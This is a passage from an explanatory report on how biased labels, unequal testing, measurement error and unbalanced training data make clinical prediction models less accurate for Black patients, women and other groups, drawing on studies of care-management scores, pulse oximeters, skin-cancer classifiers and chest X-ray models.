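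The problem was using cost as a proxy label, a recorded outcome that stands in for the one that matters, which here was need. Label bias arises when a proxy systematically understates the true outcome for some people more than for others. Random label errors do much less harm because they aren't skewed for or against anyone.

An audit can miss label bias entirely, depending on what it compares the score with. The calibration test that Obermeyer and colleagues used can be written as

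E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

where R is the score and Y is the outcome. In words, Black and White patients with the same score should have the same average outcome. The auditor has to decide what Y is. With Y as next year's cost, the algorithm passes. With Y as the number of chronic conditions, it fails badly. Better predictions of cost would not help, because a model that predicts cost more accurately also reproduces the spending gap more accurately.

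Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) point out in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that a model can pass a common test such as calibration or equal error rates across groups and still preserve a bias already present in the recorded outcome.

Industry auditors also judged these algorithms by cost. In 2016, the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, including this one, and measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. A careful buyer who read that evaluation would have found no warning about race and health. A hospital could have found the problem before deployment by comparing the health of Black and white patients with equal scores.

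The study shows that Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same chance of help. It can't show whether Black patients were worse off than they would have been without the algorithm, because it had no group of patients without a score. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 19.2% of the programme, and doctors working unaided might have enrolled fewer of them.

### Is illness the right measure of who should get help?

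Obermeyer and colleagues judged the score by how well it tracked illness, but a care-management programme is supposed to go to the people it will help. Health systems often treat the two as the same by assuming that the neediest patients benefit most. This is convenient because estimating how much each patient would gain is much harder than predicting who will be ill. But the assumption fails for some patients, such as those too ill to use a care coordinator.

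The programme exists partly to save money, but predicting total cost has almost no advantage even for that purpose. Patients with the highest future costs may offer the most to save, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the manufacturer's choice was reasonable on its face. Obermeyer (2025), in *Lowering the Cost of Healthcare*, also told a committee of the US House of Representatives that AI can cut costs and improve quality together. But care-management programmes save money mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and they raise spending on primary care and help at home. The savings are therefore in avoidable costs. The model trained on total cost captured 18.7% of these and the model trained on chronic conditions captured 18.2%, a difference about as large as the margin of error.

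The objection about benefit therefore weakens the numbers more than the conclusion. The study didn't measure what the programme did for any patient, so we don't know how many hospital stays or deaths the poor ranking caused. A group chosen by benefit might be more or less than 26.7% Black. But the patients whom the score ranked too low had worse-controlled blood pressure and diabetes, which a nurse, regular appointments and the right drugs can improve, so they probably had at least as much to gain as healthier patients with the same score.

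The count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of health, because it includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed and recorded. Black patients at this hospital had fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.31 a year versus 4.94) despite being sicker. If doctors missed more illness among Black patients, the true health gap was larger than 26.3%, and a model trained on recorded conditions would still understate Black patients' needs, though by less than a model trained on cost. The count also gives every condition the same weight, so an underactive thyroid adds as much as heart failure.

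Laboratory results partly solve this problem, since a blood sugar reading doesn't depend on a doctor's opinion. But patients have a result only if somebody ordered the test.

In a 2023 interview for the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias*, Obermeyer advised choosing labels that measure the care people need rather than the care they get. For people whose blood pressure has been taken, for instance, a developer can use the reading itself as the label.

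He described a study of knee pain in which the choice of label helped Black patients. They report more knee pain than White patients even when radiologists grade their X-rays as equally arthritic. The researchers trained a model to predict the pain each patient reported instead of the radiologist's grade, the usual target. The model explained pain better than the grades did for all patients, and the improvement was greatest for Black patients. The grading system, he noted, came from studies of English coal miners in the 1940s and 1950s, all of them white men. In this case, patients' own reports were a better measure of what mattered than the radiologists' grades.

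### When extra data makes label bias worse

Developers often give a model every variable they have, reasoning that useful variables will improve it and useless ones will do no harm. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) prove in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that this reasoning can fail when the label is a biased proxy.

Their main example comes from criminal justice. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer to collect the same record there. The same policing also makes a future arrest more likely, so adding the neighbourhood to a model that predicts arrests raises this person's score, although they are the less likely of the two to offend.

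Suppose two patients each have three recorded conditions. The first sees doctors often and has no others. The second rarely gets an appointment and has two more that nobody has found. A model that uses only the recorded conditions gives them the same score. If the model also uses last year's spending, the first patient scores higher, because people who spent more last year tend to spend more next year. The model now predicts cost more accurately but ranks the patient with greater need lower.

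The formal result compares two models that predict a proxy Y′, such as cost, in place of the true outcome Y, such as need. The simpler model uses inputs X to predict E[Y′ | X], and the fuller one adds a variable Z to predict E[Y′ | X, Z]. If the fuller model's predictions have zero or negative correlation with Y among people with the same X, then the simpler model's average squared error on Y is at least as low as the fuller one's.

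The proof is short. For any prediction Ŷ, the average squared error is

E[(Ŷ − Y)²] = E[Y²] + E[Ŷ²] − 2E[YŶ]

The first term is the same for both models. Adding Z spreads the predictions out, so the second term rises or stays the same. Extra information normally reduces the error by making predictions track Y more closely, which increases the last term. Under the stated condition the last term doesn't grow, so the error can't fall.

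When the fuller model's prediction is linear in Z, this means a developer should leave Z out if, with the other inputs held fixed, it rises with the proxy and falls with the true outcome, or the reverse. If the proxy differs from the truth only by independent random noise, the usual advice holds and more inputs help. A developer can check how Z relates to cost but often has no record of true need, so applying this rule requires an assumption about how the data were generated.

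Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tested the idea on a synthetic copy of the hospital's records, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released instead of the real ones to protect patients' privacy. They trained one model to predict future cost from 150 inputs, including race, sex, age and past spending, and another from only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients.

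This suggests that a hospital with only cost data to train on could easily fix part of the problem by dropping some inputs. But the experiment dropped past spending and the demographic variables together, so it doesn't show which of them caused the harm. The result also conflicts somewhat with the usual advice to collect richer data on underserved patients, which helps only if the label is sound.

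### What happened to cost-based scores

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer after they had finished their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on its own national data from 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores.

The two teams then changed the label to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the model's inputs and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Because only the label had changed, this is strong evidence that the label caused most of the excess. It is weaker evidence of how patients would fare, since the figure comes from running the revised model on stored data and the company had not yet put the change into a product when the 2019 paper came out.

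*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) drew on work with dozens of healthcare providers, insurers, technology companies and regulators, and reported biased algorithms throughout the health system. In the Commonwealth Fund interview, Obermeyer said his team had examined the cost predictors that several private and government insurers used to manage their patients, and that these predictors "were all biased". He thought that changing the label would work there too, but he did not make clear how many of the insurers had tried it.

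He also described organisations that could hardly have fixed the problem even if they had wanted to. Most had no list of the algorithms they used, and none had anyone responsible for those algorithms. When his team suggested listing the algorithms and checking each one's results, every organisation said it sounded like a lot of work. The manufacturer estimated that the original algorithm alone screened 70 million Americans a year.

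Five years after the study, Obermeyer (2024), in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, told the Senate Finance Committee that many of the biased algorithms were still in use. Developers were still selling cost predictions as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs". He asked Congress to have public insurance programmes such as Medicare and Medicaid pay only for algorithms whose makers state plainly what they predict, and to have each one tested on independent data, overall and by group. Hospitals could still buy an algorithm that predicts cost, but they would know that was what it predicted.

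Much of the public account of these scores since 2019 comes from Obermeyer, who has had unusual access and co-founded a company that offers developers free, philanthropically funded tests of their algorithms. The 2019 study demonstrated the problem only for Black patients. Obermeyer infers from the mechanism that it also affects poor, rural and less-educated patients, which is plausible because any group that gets less care than it needs will have costs that understate its needs.

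He made a similar argument to the Senate about algorithms that help insurers decide which claims to pay. He said that if people have unjustly refused some patients' claims, a model trained on those decisions will go on refusing them. *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, from the US health policy research organisation KFF, cites a 2025 survey across 16 states in which 84% of health insurers reported using AI or machine learning for purposes such as fraud detection and prior authorisation, the approval an insurer requires before treatment. The survey did not measure bias, so it is unknown how often these tools repeat unjust refusals.

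By 2026 health systems had better options than in 2019. They could train algorithms to predict illness or avoidable costs, or rank patients by predicted benefit, as one group of clinics in Washington State has done. It is much less clear how many have switched. Obermeyer discussed how far the industry had come in KFF's podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (June 2026). There appears to be no public count of the cost-based scores still in use, and a health system that keeps no list of its algorithms couldn't contribute to one.

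## What goes wrong when the label depends on who received care?

A care-management score trained on diagnosed illness instead of cost would still depend on access to care, because doctors can't record a disease that nobody has tested for. Developers who train models on hospital records usually label untested patients as healthy. If doctors test one of two equally ill groups less, that group looks healthier in the data than it is.

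Many models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, take their labels from laboratory results and count untested patients as free of sepsis. Developers do this because a model that left those patients out would apply only to patients whom doctors chose to test. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, named unequal testing rates between groups "disparate censorship" and described how a model can make them worse. A model trained on such records underestimates risk in the less-tested group. Doctors who follow it then order even fewer tests for that group, so the next model's training data contain fewer of the group's cases.

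### How missing diagnoses hide missed cases

Suppose group B has 100 cases of a disease, and doctors have found and recorded 60 of them. The model flags 54 of those 60 and 10 of the other 40. An evaluator who has only the hospital's records divides 54 by 60 and reports a sensitivity of 90%. The true sensitivity is 64%, because the model flagged 64 of the 100 people who had the disease. The evaluator also counts the 10 unrecorded cases as false alarms, so the model would score better if it missed them.

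Comparing groups can also miss the problem. Suppose group A also has 100 cases, and doctors recorded 95 of them. The model flags 85 of the recorded cases and one of the five unrecorded ones, so group A's measured sensitivity is 89% and its true sensitivity is 86%. Group B's measured sensitivity is one point higher than group A's, but its true sensitivity is 22 points lower.

The model does worse on unrecorded cases because it learns from their incorrect labels. If doctors often overlook heart attacks that begin with unusual symptoms, the records label many of those patients "healthy". Training on these records then lowers the model's scores for everyone who resembles them.

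Medical researchers call the evaluator's mistake verification bias, which Begg and Greenes described in 1983. It arises when only some patients get the definitive test. Machine learning researchers call the wider problem selective labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites work by Corbin and colleagues showing that evaluating a model only on patients with recorded outcomes can give a badly wrong estimate of its performance on everyone else.

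### When undertesting widens the gap

Unequal testing rates are not always a fault, since one group may need fewer tests. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens therefore separate them from undertesting, which means fewer tests at the same level of risk. Write P_A(t | r) for the chance that a group A patient with risk r gets the test, and P_B(t | r) for group B. Doctors undertest group B if

∫ max(0, P_A(t | r) − P_B(t | r)) dr > 0

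Within some range of risk, group B patients are less likely than group A patients to get the test. This can happen even when the overall testing rates match. If doctors test 30% of each group and group B is much sicker, group B is probably undertested.

Undertesting does not always make a model less accurate for one group than for another. Suppose the groups have the same mix of symptoms and test results, and the same symptoms carry the same risk in both. The model then cannot tell the groups apart, so the diagnoses missing from group B lower everyone's scores equally.

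Real groups usually differ, and Chang, Sjoding and Wiens simulated this. They created two equally sized groups of patients and determined who was ill from 10 characteristics assigned to each patient. They then raised the risk threshold for testing one group, trained a model on the resulting records, and checked it against the true illnesses. When they undertested the higher-risk group, the gap in AUC between the groups grew as testing fell. When they undertested the lower-risk group, the gap never exceeded 0.01, because that group had few cases to miss.

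They also varied what the characteristics meant in each group, as when women's heart attacks produce different symptoms from men's. Gaps appeared again, even though the groups had the same mix of characteristics. In theory, doctors can avoid a gap if they choose whom to test based on the true risk factors within each group, so that they miss only the milder cases. Doctors who judge women by men's symptoms would not meet that condition.

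These results probably understate the harm, because the AUC does not account for the decision threshold. The simulated low-risk group kept a good AUC even when doctors missed nearly all of its cases. But missed diagnoses also lower a group's risk estimates, which leaves more of its patients below the threshold.

### How unequal is testing in practice?

The best direct evidence comes from emergency departments in Boston and Ann Arbor. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared Black and White patients across about 878,000 visits. At the Boston hospital, 69.6% of White patients and 60.5% of Black patients had a complete blood count, a gap of 9.1 points, but the median White patient was also nine years older. Matching Black and White patients on age, sex, complaint and urgency score reduced the gap to 1.7 points.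 For blood cultures, which detect infection in the bloodstream, the rates were 10.3% for White patients and 9.5% for Black patients.

However, Black patients were tested more often than White patients for troponin, a marker of heart damage. Among the paired patients in Boston, the rates were 19.3% and 17.2%, and the difference in Ann Arbor was similar. A heart-attack model trained at these hospitals might therefore have more complete labels for Black patients than for White patients, while an infection model would have less complete labels for Black patients.

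These gaps are much smaller than the one in the worked example, where group B's records lacked 40% of its cases. Black patients had about 8% fewer blood cultures than similar White patients. The study doesn't show whether Black patients had too few cultures or White patients too many, and it covers only people who reached an emergency department. Gaps may be larger in screening and primary care, where a patient without a regular doctor may never be tested.

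### Why statistics alone can't fill in the missing labels

The simplest repair is to train only on patients who had the test, but this discards most of the data, and the resulting model may not apply to anyone else. For example, suppose 1,000 patients with chest pain have a normal electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors test the 50 whose symptoms worry them most and find a heart attack in 15. Of the 950 they don't test, 10 are having one. The true risk with a normal ECG is 2.5%, but among the tested patients it is 30%. A model trained only on the tested patients, with the ECG as its only input, would estimate the risk at 30%. If doctors test every patient with an abnormal ECG and 20% of them are having a heart attack, the model would rate a normal ECG as more dangerous than an abnormal one.

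*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* analyses this failure for acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks. The failure arises when doctors choose whom to test using information that the model doesn't have.

Reweighting is a more careful fix. If doctors tested half of the group B patients with a given set of symptoms, each tested patient counts twice in training, to also represent an untested one. This works if the records contain everything that influenced the decision to test. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues point out that this is hard to guarantee, and that removing race from the model's inputs doesn't solve the problem because other inputs are correlated with race.

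Distribution shift makes it harder to correct for missing outcomes. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) estimated how well a model trained on one hospital's intensive care patients would perform at three others, where an outcome was known only if a doctor had ordered the relevant blood test in the first 12 or 24 hours. Methods that corrected only for the change of hospital, only for the missing outcomes, or for both in a simple combination could misstate the model's performance. A hospital that buys a model from elsewhere usually has both problems, and it can't check the corrected estimate because it doesn't have the missing results.

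### When everyone gets the test but the test errs

Testing all patients equally would not be enough if the test were less accurate for some of them. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger, shines red and infrared light through it, and estimates the share of haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. It tends to read too high in people with darker skin, compared with the reference method of measuring oxygen directly in blood from an artery.

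Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five fingertip pulse oximeters that the National Health Service in England had supplied to COVID patients for home use. They took 11,018 paired readings from 903 patients on ventilators in 24 intensive care units, and measured skin tone with an instrument rather than relying on recorded race. Readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher in patients with darker skin than in those with lighter skin, depending on the device.

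The pulse oximeters missed low oxygen levels more often on darker skin. The home scheme told patients to seek help at a reading of 94% or below. Among patients whose true level was 92% or lower, the devices read above 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of measurements on darker skin, compared with 1.2% to 26.9% on lighter skin. The false-negative rate was 2.3 to 7.1 times as high on darker skin, depending on the device.

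A small average error can do this because many readings fall close to the threshold. Suppose a device's readings for lighter-skinned patients with low oxygen average 93.5%, with a standard deviation of two points. About 40% of those readings will be above the 94% threshold. If the average is 1.5 points higher for darker-skinned patients with low oxygen, 69% of their readings will be above it.

Martin and colleagues studied cheap home devices on very ill people, so their figures may not apply to hospital monitors, but the pattern also appears in hospital data. *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* used five large US databases and found that dangerously low oxygen despite an acceptable reading was more common in Asian, Black and Hispanic patients than in White patients. Patients with undetected low oxygen were more likely to die in hospital,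 even though their organs were working about as well as other patients' at the time of the blood test. This doesn't prove that the false reading caused the deaths. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found the same racial difference on general wards in US veterans' hospitals.

An oximeter's error can enter a clinical model through an input or a label. If the reading is an input to a model that predicts which patients will deteriorate, a reading that is too high makes the model underestimate the risk. If the reading determines the label, for instance because the developers define low oxygen as a reading of 92% or below, some darker-skinned patients who are short of oxygen are labeled healthy in the training data. An arterial blood test might correct those labels, but a doctor who sees a reassuring reading has less reason to order one.

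*Contactless Oxygen Monitoring with Gated Transformer* (2022) describes a model, trained on oximeter readings, that estimates blood oxygen from a person's breathing. The oximeters gave Black subjects a higher average than White subjects, but the model's estimates for the two groups were closer together. Breathing has no direct connection with skin colour, so the model had little information with which to reproduce the difference. But it may only have spread the oximeters' error across everyone, and the comparison had no arterial measurements that could show whether it did.

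Subtracting a fixed amount from Black patients' readings does not fix the errors, because it lowers their average without reducing their scatter. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) found that Black patients' errors were more scattered as well as higher on average, and that these patients had a 67% higher chance of a large error.

Regulators have moved slowly. The FDA first warned about the problem in 2021, according to MedTech Dive. In January 2025 it published a draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, with recommendations for testing and labelling new devices. It also asked makers of oximeters already on the market to check them for differences by skin pigmentation and send in the data. But the draft is not binding, and the FDA's 2013 guidance stands until a final version replaces it. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*,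 the agency's list of planned documents, included oximeters only under the heading "Under Construction". *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that a final version is now among the second-tier priorities for fiscal 2027, which the agency will publish if resources permit.

Manufacturers have begun to advertise better devices. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reports the company's figure of 1.6% for the sensor's typical error across diverse skin tones. A hospital would still need the false-negative rate for each skin tone, because the typical error combines readings that are too high with readings that are too low.

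### A label that asked the patient

The knee pain study that Obermeyer described to the Commonwealth Fund avoided both problems, because its label was each patient's own pain score on a standard questionnaire. Its data came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which followed people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* reports that the researchers trained a neural network on X-rays from 2,877 people and tested it on another 1,295, whom they had set aside before any analysis.

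Radiologists' grades of knee damage accounted for 9% of the difference in pain between Black patients and others, and the network's scores accounted for 43%. If Black patients reported pain 10 points worse on average, the difference between Black patients and others with the same grade would be about 9.1 points, and between those with the same network score it would be about 5.7 points. Results were similar for patients with lower incomes and less education.

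According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, some people had wondered whether causes outside the knee, such as stress, were adding to these patients' pain. The study suggests that much of the explanation was in the X-rays and the grading system missed it. This matters for treatment because doctors use severity when they decide who gets a knee replacement. The training data mattered as well as the label, since a network trained without any Black patients did worse than networks trained on equally large sets that included them.

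More than half of the difference remained unexplained. We also can't rule out from the 43% figure alone that the network partly recognised race or poverty in the images, which would shrink the difference without revealing anything about the knee. There appears to be no published replication on X-rays from ordinary clinics. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, a 2026 review of models with a related purpose, warns that the Osteoarthritis Initiative's participants were about 79% White and that its X-rays followed research protocols that clinics don't use. Only nine of the reviewed studies (27%) tested a model on independent data, and eight of those used the same second dataset, where the models scored lower.

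### What the remedies cost

A hospital can estimate how many cases it has missed by testing a random sample of the patients doctors didn't test. Suppose the 40 unrecorded cases in group B are among 700 untested patients. Testing 350 of them at random would find about 20 cases, and the model would have flagged about five of those. That is enough to show that the model catches a much smaller share of the unrecorded cases than of the recorded ones, although the estimated share of about 25% could be off by 20 percentage points either way. The 20 patients would also get a diagnosis they would otherwise have missed.

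Whether 350 extra tests are worth it depends on the test. A blood sample is cheap, but few hospitals could justify an invasive heart examination for people with no clear reason to have one. Patients can also refuse, and those who refuse may differ from those who agree. Auditing takes more tests when the disease is rare. If only one untested patient in 200 had the disease, finding 20 cases would take about 4,000 tests.

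The hospital can calculate bounds on the model's true sensitivity without testing more patients, but the range may be too wide to act on. If the hospital believes that it has missed 40 of group B's 100 cases, the true sensitivity is 54% if the model flagged none of them and 94% if it flagged them all. For group A, with five missed cases, the range is 85% to 90%. The hospital therefore knows much less about group B, even though the measured figures are almost identical. Without an outside estimate of how many cases it has missed, it can't set a useful lower limit.

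Labels less tied to access cost money at the start, because somebody has to ask every patient the same questions or take the same measurements, whether or not a doctor would have ordered them. The knee study used a cohort with these data already collected, but most diseases have no such cohort. Patients' own reports also work better for pain than for an illness without symptoms, such as early kidney disease.

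A developer who lacks the resources for this can still look for warning signs. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens suggest comparing the groups' recorded characteristics and estimating how ill a patient in each group has to be before a doctor orders the test. They had no reliable way to detect undertesting when the same symptoms carry different risks in different groups, and recommended relying on medical knowledge in that case.

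Si, Collins and colleagues (2026) warn in *From bedside to bench* that bias from unequal access may be hard to measure, and that some modelling methods meant to reduce inequality have made it worse. They suggest that sometimes it may be better to leave the model alone and change how the clinic uses it, for example by setting a lower decision threshold for an underserved group. The clinic would then have to choose the threshold without knowing how many cases it had been missing in that group.

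## Does the make-up of the training data explain the failures, and does adding data fix them?

Even with correct labels, a model could still do worse for a group that supplies few of the training records. Training adjusts a model to lower its average error, and each group counts towards that average in proportion to its size. Suppose group A makes up 95% of patients and group B the other 5%, and the model misclassifies 6% of group A and 20% of group B. The overall error is 0.95 × 6% + 0.05 × 20% = 6.7%, which looks fine despite the much higher error in group B.

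Training to minimise average error also favours group A. If group A makes up 95% of the training data and group B the other 5%, a change that lowers group A's error by 0.1 percentage points and raises group B's by 1 point still lowers the average, by 0.095 − 0.05 = 0.045 points. A flexible model can avoid this trade-off by learning a separate pattern for each group, but it needs enough examples from each. If 10% of 1,000 training patients have the disease, about five of the 100 cases come from group B.

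The usual advice is therefore to collect more data from the underserved group. That should work when a lack of data caused the gap, and the clearest example of such a gap comes from skin cancer.

### Skin cancer on dark skin

Many skin-cancer models learned from public image archives that contain few images of dark skin. *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions*, a 2026 review, reports that mainstream models still rely on the same few archives. Before 2022, no public test set had biopsy-proven cancers on dark skin, so developers could not easily check how well their models worked on it.

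Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, built an image set called Diverse Dermatology Images from 656 photographs of skin lesions that Stanford doctors had biopsied between 2010 and 2020. They tried to match each lesion on dark skin with one on light skin that had the same diagnosis and came from a patient of the same sex and similar age. This gave them 207 photographs of dark skin, 48 showing cancers, and 208 of light skin, 49 showing cancers. They then ran three well-known models on the photographs.

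| Model | AUC in earlier tests | AUC, light skin | AUC, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

On dark skin, DeepDerm ranked lesions no better than chance. At the decision threshold from its original data, it caught 69% of the cancers on light skin (roughly 34 of 49) and 23% of those on dark skin (roughly 11 of 48). ModelDerm caught 41% and 12%, respectively. The HAM 10000 model classified most lesions as benign regardless of skin tone.

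Skin tone accounts for the smaller part of the fall in AUC, since all three models also did much worse on light skin than before. The new photographs included rare diseases, and doctors had found every lesion suspicious enough to biopsy. When Daneshjou and colleagues kept only common diseases, ModelDerm's AUC was no longer lower on dark skin, but the other two models still did worse there.

They then fine-tuned DeepDerm and the HAM 10000 model by continuing their training on the new photographs. DeepDerm's AUC rose to 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and the other model's rose to 0.74 and 0.77. Fairness training methods that added no new images had not narrowed DeepDerm's gap. These results are good evidence that the gap came from a lack of suitable images. They are weaker evidence that the fine-tuned models would work elsewhere, because the images used for fine-tuning and testing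 came from the same Stanford collection.

The new images also had biopsy results, which many image collections lack. Three dermatologists judged from the photographs whether each lesion was cancer, and their majority vote caught 72% of the cancers on light skin and 59% of those on dark skin. A developer who adds thousands of dark-skin photographs that dermatologists labeled from the pictures alone would therefore also add many cancers mislabeled as benign.

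The gap has persisted beyond these models. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* pooled 18 studies and found an overall AUC of about 0.88, but a tendency towards higher accuracy on lighter skin. In early 2026, Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues, in *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the same 656 photographs and asked for the three most likely diagnoses for each. A model scored 3 points for ranking the biopsy diagnosis first, 2 for second, 1 for third and 0 for leaving it out.

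For cancers, ChatGPT averaged 1.37 points on light skin and 0.69 on dark skin, while Gemini averaged 2.10 and 0.65. Gemini was more accurate overall but not for cancers on dark skin, so a clinic that switched from ChatGPT to Gemini would have gained accuracy and widened the gap between light and dark skin. Stating the patient's skin type in the prompt did not significantly help either model. The study can't show whether a shortage of dark-skin images is still the cause, because it examined only the models' outputs.

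### Was the kidney model short of women?

In 2019 Google's AI subsidiary DeepMind described a model that predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead with an AUC of 0.921. The developers used the records of 703,782 US veterans, 94% of them men. The model caught 56.0% of episodes in men and 44.8% in women.

DeepMind did not release the model, so Jie Cao and colleagues built an approximation from the records of 278,813 patients at 118 veterans' hospitals. They tested it there and on 165,359 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, half of them by women. Cao (2024) reports in *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models* that the AUC for kidney injury of any severity was similar for women and men at both places. For severe injury, the AUC was lower for women (first two rows of the table).

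| Model | Tested at | AUC, women | AUC, men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Veterans' hospitals | 0.711 | 0.839 | 0.13 |
| Original | Michigan | 0.763 | 0.827 | 0.06 |
| Updated with Michigan data | Michigan | 0.855 | 0.886 | 0.03 |
| Updated with Michigan data | Veterans' hospitals | 0.691 | 0.828 | 0.14 |

The team added ten decision trees, fitted to Michigan patients, to the original model's 160. Half of those patients were women. If the model had failed women only because it had seen too few of them, the update should have narrowed the gap between women and men at both Michigan and the veterans' hospitals. It halved the gap at Michigan but did not help women at the veterans' hospitals.

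To test whether the model did worse on women veterans because they differ from other women, the team drew a sample of Michigan women with the same average age as the women veterans and the same shares who were White, had chronic kidney disease or had heart failure. The updated model's AUC in that sample was 0.856, almost the same as for all Michigan women. Cao concludes that the way the veterans' hospitals treat women is a more likely explanation, though the study did not observe their care directly.

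The Michigan result doesn't show that adding women caused the improvement, because the update also trained the model on Michigan data, and men's AUC there rose too, from 0.827 to 0.886. Women gained more, about nine points against six, so their larger share of the new data may have mattered. Separating the two effects would have required an update with Michigan men only.

The result at the veterans' hospitals is less certain than it looks in the table. Only 94 women in the veterans' cohort developed severe injury in hospital, and the test set contained a fifth of the patients, so the women's AUC there depends on roughly 19 women with severe injury. The 95% confidence interval for the original AUC of 0.711 runs from 0.652 to 0.770, and even that is probably too narrow, because it treats predictions made every six hours for the same woman as independent. The drop from 0.711 to 0.691 could easily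 be chance, although some gap between women and men is probably real. The cohort had too few women with severe injury to measure the model's performance for women well, or to explain it.

The team found no comparable differences by race, which Cao suggests may be because Black patients made up about 20% of the veterans. As far as the record shows, the gap for women harmed nobody, because the veterans' health system had not put DeepMind's model into use.

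### Missed disease on chest X-rays

Models trained on the large chest X-ray collections miss more disease in women, even though women are not scarce in the data. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained models on three public collections, from Boston, Stanford and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and on a pool of all three with 707,626 images. They measured how often the models predicted "no finding", meaning no disease, for patients who were ill.

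In the Boston data this happened more often to women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid, and more often to Hispanic women than to White women. Women and patients under 20 also had the highest rates in the pooled data, so combining three sources did not remove the pattern. Women supplied between 41% and 48% of the images in each collection, but patients under 20 supplied only 2% in Boston, so scarcity could still explain their higher rate.

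The NIH collection was an exception, because there the model missed disease most often in men and in patients over 80. But only 37 of the test images labelled "no finding" came from patients over 80. The NIH hospital also admits only patients whose illness its doctors are studying, so its X-rays are a poor guide to other hospitals.

The models missed disease most often in the same groups that they least often wrongly called ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues take this as a sign that the models consistently lean towards "healthy" for these patients, since a model that was merely less accurate for them would make more errors of both kinds. Differences in prevalence can produce such a lean. Suppose 100 of 1,000 young patients and 500 of 1,000 older ones are ill. The model misses 30 of the ill young patients (30%) and 75 of the ill older ones (15%), and correctly clears 720 healthy young patients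 and 250 healthy older ones. Ill young patients are twice as likely to be missed, yet only 4% of the young patients the model clears are ill, against 23% of the older ones.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also found that ill women and ill young patients were more likely to get a false all-clear, but that an all-clear was more often correct for women than for men, and for the young than for the old. If low prevalence is the cause, adding X-rays of young people won't close the gap, because most of those people will be healthy too.

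Biased labels are the other possible cause. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and nobody had checked whether it worked equally well for all groups. The reports may also lack diagnoses that the radiologists missed. Adding data with the same labeling errors would only train the model to reproduce them more precisely.

Newer models such as CheXzero can answer questions about diseases without being trained on disease labels. CheXzero, a vision-language model, learned by matching X-rays with the text of their reports. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested it on collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. On 666 Stanford images it matched or beat three radiologists at detecting several conditions, with AUCs of 0.917 to 0.938. But the differences in missed disease between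 men and women, young and old, and Black and White patients were larger for the model than for the radiologists.

A hospital that replaced these radiologists with the model would keep its overall accuracy but widen its gaps between groups, which is a reversal at least in the milder sense. However, the test set has only 666 images, and a group such as Black women makes up only a fraction of them.

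Yang and colleagues examined 48 findings that the model detected reasonably well on the Spanish images. The rate of missed cases differed between men and women by more than five percentage points for 31 of them, and the largest difference was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules. The rate differed between the youngest adults and patients over 80 by more than 20 points for 45 of the 48.

The team also built a simple classifier on the model's internal features to test whether they contained information about patients' sex and race. It identified sex with an AUC of 0.92 and Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, whereas radiologists looking at the same images did little better than chance on race. The model could therefore be using demographic information to judge disease, but the test shows only that the information is present. Removing this information from X-ray models can itself cause problems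 when a model moves to a new hospital.

### What happens when a hospital adds data

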